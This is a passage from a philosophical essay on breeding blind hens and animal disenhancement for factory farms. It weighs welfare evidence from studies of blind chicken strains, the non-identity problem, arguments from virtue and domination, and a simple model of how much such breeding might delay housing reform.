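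They first argue that Wilbur may lose some pleasure, because good experiences may depend partly on contrast with bad ones. They acknowledge rival theories on which the two are independent. He may also never experience flow, the absorption that comes when a task is just hard enough for one's skills. Flow lies between boredom and anxiety, and they speculate that an animal incapable of either could not reach it. A hedonist can accept these points as reasons to check whether the pleasure Wilbur loses outweighs the suffering he avoids.

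The main argument concerns goods other than pleasure. Wilbur can enjoy the company of other pigs, but Monsó and Hintze think that his relationships would be superficial. He would not miss a companion who died, and he could never quarrel, so he could never make up afterwards. Shriver had suggested that cows might stop calling for their calves after separation, and he counted this in favour of his proposal. Monsó and Hintze reply that a mother's love which causes no grief at separation has lost something crucial, perhaps so much that it should no longer be called love.

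Their best evidence concerns care. In one experiment, rats on anti-anxiety drugs were far less likely to free a trapped rat, but they would still open the same kind of restrainer to get chocolate, so the drug had not simply made them sluggish. In another, when researchers blocked the hormone oxytocin in prairie voles, the voles stopped consoling companions that had been through a painful procedure. Farm animals may show similar concern, since calves prefer to spend time with other calves that have recently had a painful treatment. An animal that cannot feel distress may not care about distress in others.

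A pig that was always content would also have less agency. Boredom pushes an animal to explore, and failure teaches it to do better, so the pig would have less reason to do anything. Monsó and Hintze also count the loss of a form of political participation. Animals that balk, attack or escape are telling us how they want us to treat them, and Wilbur would never object to anything. This last argument counts against ordinary breeding much more than Gavrell Ortiz's position needs to, since farmers have selected animals for docility for thousands of years.

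This approach is more promising than integrity because it identifies whom the loss is bad for. A pig cares about other pigs, so companionship meets the Resonance Constraint that Shriver and McConnachie used against integrity.

Some of the losses look exaggerated, however. Monsó and Hintze say that Wilbur's companions would become interchangeable because he feels only pleasure around all of them, but he could feel more pleasure with one than with another, and so have a favourite. Likewise, a pig that enjoys rooting more than lying down has a reason to get up and root. The rat experiment shows that distress motivates ordinary rats to help, but it doesn't show whether affection could motivate helping in an animal built differently. Wilbur is also an extreme case. If a breeder dulled only the unpleasantness of lasting pain, as Shriver proposed, the animals would still grieve, get bored and quarrel.

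Monsó and Hintze agree with Shriver that farm animals now have few opportunities to enjoy any of these goods, and that disenhancement would be better than the status quo. It might even make some lives worth living that otherwise would not be. But they object that it would leave the animals worse off than they could be if farmers improved their surroundings instead, so they want research money to go towards those improvements.

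Little of this argument applies to the hens either, because a blind hen keeps all the feelings that Wilbur lost and can still be frightened, bored or lonely. Monsó and Hintze themselves set aside purely physical changes, such as breeding cattle without horns, as less problematic. Blindness is somewhat different, because a chicken uses her eyes to find her companions and explore her surroundings. One could therefore revise the argument to say that sight matters because it gives her access to the goods on their list. Whether the revised argument counts against blinding hens would depend on how well a blind hen manages by sound and touch. If she keeps her companions and goes on exploring, it gives no reason to object to her life, and if she doesn't, she is probably unhappy as well, so a hedonist would object too.

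### The breeder's character

Thompson ended his 2008 paper by tentatively suggesting that the trouble may lie with the people who would do such a thing, and that the project shows "the vices of pride, or arrogance, of coldness, and of calculating venality". This objection has the advantage of not needing a victim. It could also explain why people call the idea horrendous even if they grant that the hens would be better off, since the way a person does good can still reflect badly on them.

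Clare Palmer, a philosopher who replied to Thompson in 2011 and later worked with Sandøe on the blind hens, found it hard to see why we should believe that disenhancement is vicious. Unless ordinary selective breeding is also vicious, we need to know what makes disenhancement different. Researchers who sincerely want to reduce suffering and harm no animal in the process could presumably work with humility, respect and compassion.

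In a partial answer, Bovenkerk says that people who complain about playing God are usually making a secular point about hubris, the belief that we can plan and manufacture life as we like. She treats this as a warning against expecting too much control rather than a decisive objection, so Palmer's humble researcher could heed it and continue the research.

Murphy and Kabasenche (2018), in *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context*, press the point further by examining the industry's motives. They imagine producers saying that they want to improve the animals' experience, but only if production and efficiency do not suffer. They accept that nobody's motives are entirely pure and ask only for reasonable consistency. They argue that a producer who cared about hens would already be doing many of the other things that help them, and that animal agriculture leaves most of these undone. This is a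 convincing account of the likely customers for blind hens, but it doesn't apply to the researcher Palmer has in mind. Nor does a producer's lack of concern for the hens reduce whatever relief they get.

Murphy and Kabasenche's argument from domination draws on ecofeminism, which sees the oppression of women and of animals as connected. They adopt the philosopher Karen Warren's idea that domination rests on ranking some beings above others and using that ranking to justify subordinating the lower. They compare disenhancement to the lobotomy, which American doctors performed about 60,000 times between 1936 and 1956, ostensibly to relieve distress. Sixty per cent of the patients were women, although men outnumbered women in the state hospitals, and psychiatrists thought women could more easily return to domestic life afterwards. Murphy and Kabasenche fear that disenhancement, like the lobotomy,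 would make its subjects easier to manage while passing for kindness. They contrast it with the work of Temple Grandin, who noticed that cattle, with their wide field of vision, panic when they see other animals being slaughtered ahead. She advocated solid walls and curved chutes, which change the animals' surroundings rather than their eyesight.

The parallel with lobotomy is a good reason for suspicion whenever the people who gain from a change are the ones who certify that it is kind. It is weaker as an argument about the hens. Lobotomy did terrible damage to people who already existed and had other prospects, while the blind hens are stipulated to be better off than the sighted birds they replace. The farmer has complete control over the sighted birds too, so if the wrong is domination, it takes a further argument to show that the blind hens are dominated more. Murphy and Kabasenche take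 one from the sociologist Richard Twine, who argues that genetic changes increase people's control over animals because they change what the animal is.

Murphy and Kabasenche also worry about the effect on farmers. Many farmers say their relationships with their animals are among the rewards of the work. In one study of dairy workers that they cite, greater empathy and job satisfaction were associated with higher milk yields. As animals become less aware of their surroundings, farmers have less to relate to. A person with the virtue of care wants a meaningful relationship with those she cares for, so she would oppose changes that make one impossible. This is the most direct answer to Palmer, because it names a virtue and explains why disenhancement conflicts with it.

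How well the answer works depends on how far the disenhancement goes. A farmer can have a relationship with a blind hen, as many people do with blind dogs, and in a flock of thousands there is little relationship to protect even if the birds can see. The worry is far more serious for animals with no awareness, and Murphy and Kabasenche think the reasoning behind disenhancement leads to creating them. An animal bred for calmness may suffer without showing it. If experienced suffering is the whole problem, they argue, we have no reason to stop until we reach lumps that certainly feel nothing. That holds for someone who counts only suffering, but a hedonist, who also counts pleasure, may have a reason to stop earlier.

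## Where the views part: the hens' actual welfare, who is harmed, and the alternatives

Much of the argument so far is based on the assumption that blind hens would suffer less in the sheds. The evidence for this comes from one short experiment, and later work on other strains suggests the opposite.

### What happened to real blind hens

In a 1983 thesis at the University of British Columbia, *The effect of 'rc' mutation on the performance of chickens*, Ali compared blind and sighted hens over two months, with either 1,000 or 2,000 square centimetres of space per hen. The blind hens laid 12.7 per cent more eggs, took about 44 grams less feed a day from the trough and kept more of their feathers. Ali's 1985 paper with Kimberly Cheng covered hens from 20 to 28 weeks old. According to Sandøe and colleagues, it found the same pattern, along with less damage to the blind hens' combs. Ali and Cheng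 suspected that the blind birds were under less stress, but found no difference between the groups in their physiological measurements.

The extra eggs are weak evidence about welfare. The Poultry Site's *Researcher Delves Into Why Naturally Blind Chickens Perform Better* (2007) reports an explanation from Grégoy Bédécarrats, who studied a different blind strain, Smoky Joe, at the University of Guelph. In sighted birds, blue-green light reaching the retina delays sexual maturity. Blind birds lack a working retina, so they start laying earlier. Perttula and Bédécarrats (2012), in *Blindness in Smoky Joe roosters results in advanced sexual maturation*, found that blind males also mature early. If Ali's strain works the same way, the early start would look like a lasting advantage in a trial that stops at 28 weeks.

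Ali didn't test anything close to commercial crowding either. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports that a conventional American cage gives each hen 412 to 438 square centimetres, less than half the space Ali's most crowded birds had. Ali did find that density and flock size affected the blind hens' performance less. This is the closest support for Thompson's remark that blind chickens don't mind crowding, but it concerns eggs and feed, in fairly roomy conditions.

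Collins and colleagues studied another mutation, beg, which leaves chicks blind from hatching. They compared 20 blind chicks with 20 sighted ones from the same parents up to the age of six weeks. Chickens like to do things together, but the blind chicks did so less, scoring 0.3 on a synchrony index from 0 to 1, against 0.4 for the sighted chicks. A blind chick's nearest neighbour was on average 43.0 centimetres away, against 28.4 for a sighted one. The blind chicks pecked at the ground less and kept bumping into walls, feeders and each other. They also walked in circles, pecked at the air and gazed upwards at nothing. By six weeks they weighed 7.4 per cent less than the sighted chicks, although staff had helped them find food for the first fortnight.

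Blindness seemed to spare the chicks one kind of distress. Sighted chicks called more when a solid partition separated them from their pen mates than when wire mesh did, even though they could still hear and smell the others. Blind chicks called about as much in either case. Collins and colleagues think the blind chicks were probably less aware of their companions, and so less upset at being separated from them. For a hedonist this is a mixed result, because a chick that barely notices its companions are gone probably got little comfort from them while they were there.

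Kirsty Haldane's follow-up study is known only from a paper she co-wrote with Sandøe and others, which cites it as unpublished. Nearly 30 per cent of the beg chicks died, against 4 per cent of the sighted ones. The study also included chicks of the rdd strain, which hatch with sight and go blind before adulthood. As adults, the sighted hens spent 21.2 per cent of their time pecking at their surroundings, the rdd hens 13.6 per cent and the beg hens 8.2 per cent. Early sight appears to help, though rdd birds were also lighter than sighted ones from two weeks of age.

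These results conflict less than they seem to. Ali's sighted hens had pecked each other badly, which made the blind hens look good by comparison, whereas severe pecking was rare among the chicks that Collins and colleagues watched. Age also matters. Chicks have to learn to find food, and pecking injuries mostly come later, so a study of chicks shows the harms of blindness but misses most of the benefit. Studies of adults are biased the other way because they start with the birds that survived.

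In *The Effect of Blindness on the Development of Fear Response in Chickens*, Cheng (2026) measured how long birds from the strain in the 1985 paper stay frozen after being restrained, a standard test of fear. Blind birds were harder to put into that state and came out of it sooner, which would normally suggest that they were less afraid. But the mutation affects more than the eyes, and Cheng warns that blindness alone may not explain the difference. The same caution applies to the other strains. A breeder looking for the best blind hen would want to know which problems come from blindness and which from a particular gene.

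Sandøe and colleagues conclude that the balance is unlikely to favour blind hens. That is probably right for a reasonably well-run flock but less certain for the worst sheds, which are the ones the puzzle is about. Collins and colleagues allow that in some systems blindness may be "the lesser of two evils". Farmers have traditionally kept laying hens in very dim light to control pecking, and researchers have linked dim light to some of the same problems as blindness, including low activity, low body weight and poor synchrony. Sight is less useful in dim light, so a blind hen in such a shed would be missing less than one in a well-lit pen.

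The best welfare argument against blind hens may be that selective breeding can produce gentler hens that still see. William Muir and J. V. Craig kept related hens together in cages, with intact beaks and full lighting, and bred from the families that did best as a group. Muir and colleagues report that yearly mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent in five generations, while eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. However, commercial hens are usually crosses between lines. When breeders crossed the gentler hens with a commercial line, the offspring were about as aggressive as the commercial birds, so both parent lines would need the same selection.

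Selecting for gentler hens still changes the bird to suit the cage. Muir and colleagues acknowledge that gentler hens might allow tighter stocking, and say that an animal's ability to cope should not excuse extreme conditions. They are also wary of breeding out dust-bathing. A hen that no longer bathes may still want to, and she would have one less way to get rid of parasites. But if selection can prevent most of the deaths and leave hens their sight, someone who considers only welfare has little reason to choose blind hens.

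### Blind hen A and sighted hen B

Even if some future strain of blind hens has better lives in the sheds, it doesn't follow that breeding them benefits any hen. Palmer (2012), in *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?*, approaches this difficulty, known as the non-identity problem, through a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman who conceives now will have a child with serious disabilities but a life worth living. If she waits three months, she will have a healthy child. Most people think she should wait, but if she doesn't, she has not made her child worse off, because waiting would have produced a different child.

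Let A be the blind hen and B the sighted hen who would otherwise have had her place. If the breeder had chosen sighted stock, A would not have existed, and B would have lived in her place and been pecked. So breeding A blind has not made her worse off, and anyone who says it harmed her must mean something other than making her worse off. It hasn't made her better off either, so Thompson's claim that the individual birds are better off than they might have been also fails. A supporter of blind hens can say only that A's life is better than B's would have been.

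The argument applies even to an rdd hen. She could see as a chick and then went blind, so in an ordinary sense she has lost something. But she carried the mutation from conception, and the breeder could not have produced that same hen without it.

This is also why it is hard to object specifically to blind hens on a rights view like Regan's. When the breeder chooses the parents, no individual yet exists to be wronged, and the objections to what the farmer does afterwards apply equally to B. Palmer considers whether an animal might have a right not to be conceived into a wretched life, as the philosopher David Boonin has suggested for people. She is sceptical, partly because nobody would exist to hold the right if everyone respected it. Even if there were such a right, it would protect B at least as much as A, since B's life is assumed to be worse.

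The problem also applies to other animals. Palmer imagines a breeder who produces dogs that live only about two years, for families whose children soon tire of pets. The dogs enjoy their lives and would not otherwise have existed, so none of them is worse off. If a theory provides no objection to breeding blind hens because doing so harms nobody, it provides no harm-based objection to this breeder either.

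One response is to change what counts as harm. Gardner (2014), in *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, defends the view that creating someone can harm them even if their life is well worth living. Elizabeth Harman holds that causing pain or disability is a harm, measured against the healthy state normal for the species. On Harman's account, breeding A blind is a harm, but so are the wounds B would suffer, and we still have to decide which is worse. Palmer adds that it is strange for the harm to one dog to depend on how long other dogs live.

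Another response is to ask about whichever hens will be living in the shed next year, rather than about A and B in particular. This resembles a will that leaves a car to a couple's fourth child, whoever that turns out to be. Palmer thinks this approach fails for bulldogs, because the trait that causes their problems is what breeders want, so every dog that could fill the role would have it. It fits hens better, since an egg farmer wants eggs and could stock the shed with blind or sighted hens. Even so, it only gives us a way of talking about the flock, and doesn't make A better off than she would have been.

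Palmer finds the impersonal reply the most promising. On this view, a world with less suffering is better even if it is better for nobody. That gives us a reason to prefer whichever of two possible animals would have the better life. The view also avoids a moral distinction between breeding mice to develop cancer and using a drug to give healthy mice the same cancer. The same issue arises for hens if breeders can choose between a blind strain and a chemical that blinds embryos.

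The reply has unwelcome implications, and a rights theorist probably can't adopt it. If what matters is the total amount of good experience, we should apparently keep adding animals as long as each one raises the total, until there is a vast population with lives barely worth living. Parfit called the human version of this the Repugnant Conclusion. Palmer adds that we might have to manage wild places to hold fewer carnivores and more herbivores. On this view, the short-lived dogs are also acceptable if the families would otherwise have no dog at all.

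If a farmer replaces ten thousand sighted hens with ten thousand blind ones, we need only the weaker claim that, between two groups of the same size, it is better if the group with better lives exists. Someone can accept this and deny that a larger flock would be better still. The total view doesn't always favour more hens either, because each extra hen lowers the total if life in the sheds is not worth living. Palmer accepts that creating an animal to live such a life harms it, in which case the egg farmer harms both A and B, and harms B more.

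### The choice of comparison

The remaining question is what else the farmer, or the society that buys the eggs, could do. Someone who cares only about welfare can oppose using blind hens because it could block something better, but Sandøe and colleagues attach two conditions. It must be likely, not just conceivable, that people will find a better solution if they don't use blind hens, and it must be likely that using them would get in the way.

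Arianna Ferrari and Adam Henschke both replied to Thompson in 2012 and objected to taking industrial farming as given. In *Genome Editing for Farm Animal Welfare in a Non-Ideal World*, Hiekel and Ach (2025) cite Ferrari for the abolitionist position that nobody should farm animals at all. On that view, adapting animals to industrial sheds prolongs the wrong of farming them and perhaps makes it worse.

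Henschke argued that we can't judge disenhancement until we know what it is for. If Jack drives hundreds of kilometres to Chicago, visits his mother and also buys paperclips, only the visit explains the trip. Henschke thought the wish to earn more money while attracting less criticism similarly explains disenhancement in industrial farming. Reducing suffering could not justify it, because there are better ways to reduce suffering, such as ending industrial farming or paying for clean water. Henschke concluded that disenhancement has no moral or practical justification.

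Schultz-Bergin replied in *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* that the industry's aims limit what its employees can do but don't determine their motives. A scientist might join a poultry company because she can help the most hens there, even though the company won't let her abolish it. This argument seems right as a defence of the scientist, but it is less useful to a government deciding whether to permit blind hens, because a government can also change the housing rules.

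Schultz-Bergin also suggests that the puzzle may rest on two different comparisons. On the standard theories, blind hens are an improvement on the hens we have now. But intuitively we may be comparing them with a world that has no such sheds, and blind hens look like a step away from that world. If so, the theories and our intuitions don't conflict. Some of Ryan and Weary's respondents rejected the crowded housing itself, which fits this explanation. It won't satisfy Webster, who claimed that blind hens are no improvement even on current practice.

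Hiekel and Ach try to connect the two comparisons. Adapting John Rawls, they ask whether a reform is politically possible, likely to bring us closer to the ideal, and morally tolerable in the meantime. In their ideal, we give equal weight to the equal interests of humans and animals. A breeding project must first improve welfare compared with the parent generation, and must then be the least bad option available. Featherless chickens fail the first requirement because, although they cope better with heat, they are more affected by cold, rain, sun and injury. Breeding for disease resistance does well because animals would still benefit from it on a better farm. Even acceptable projects are justified only as a transition, while those responsible are seriously working towards farming without animals, or at least without slaughter.

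On present evidence, blindness in hens, like featherlessness in chickens, solves one problem and creates several more. Even if it did reduce suffering in a bad shed, it would become a handicap once the housing improved, because a hen with room to range and things to explore has far more use for her eyes than a hen in a bare cage.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, proposed a simpler standard in its 2021 report on genome editing and farmed animal breeding. It said that nobody should breed animals merely to help them endure poor conditions. That would rule out blind hens even if they suffered less than sighted ones. Someone who counts only welfare could still support the policy, arguing that exceptions would reduce the pressure on farmers to improve conditions. Whether the policy does more good than harm depends on how long breeding blind hens would delay reform.

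Suppose, for example, that a flock's welfare is −10 a year with sighted hens in current housing, −6 with blind hens in the same housing, and +2 with sighted hens in reformed housing. Suppose also that without blind hens, reform would come after 10 years, and that we total the flock's welfare over 30 years.

| Policy | Before reform | After reform | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted hens, reform after 10 years | 10 × −10 | 20 × 2 | −60 |
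| Blind hens, no delay | 10 × −6 | 20 × 2 | −20 |
| Blind hens, 5-year delay | 15 × −6 | 15 × 2 | −60 |
| Blind hens, 10-year delay | 20 × −6 | 10 × 2 | −100 |

Using blind hens improves welfare by 4 units a year for ten years, or 40 in all. Each year that they delay reform loses 8 units, the difference between a blind hen's score of −6 and the +2 expected after reform. So blind hens are the better choice only if they delay reform by less than five years. If they might prevent reform for the full 30 years but would otherwise not delay it, they would be worth using only if the chance of preventing it were below one in four. These limits also depend on the welfare figures. If blind hens scored −9, the gain would be only 10 units and each year of delay would lose 11, so a delay of eleven months would cancel the benefit.

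The longer reform takes, the stronger the case for using blind hens, because doing so would help for more years. Hiekel and Ach are pessimistic about reform, pointing out that world meat production rose by 51 per cent between 2001 and 2021. But the European Union passed a ban on conventional battery cages in 1999, and it took effect in 2012.

No one knows how long blind hens would delay reform. Farmers replace laying flocks every year or two, so they could return to sighted birds quickly if breeders had kept the sighted lines going. The delay would be longer if lawmakers and shoppers decided that the pecking problem was solved. But blind hens could also speed up reform if disgust at the birds led people to examine conditions in the sheds more closely.
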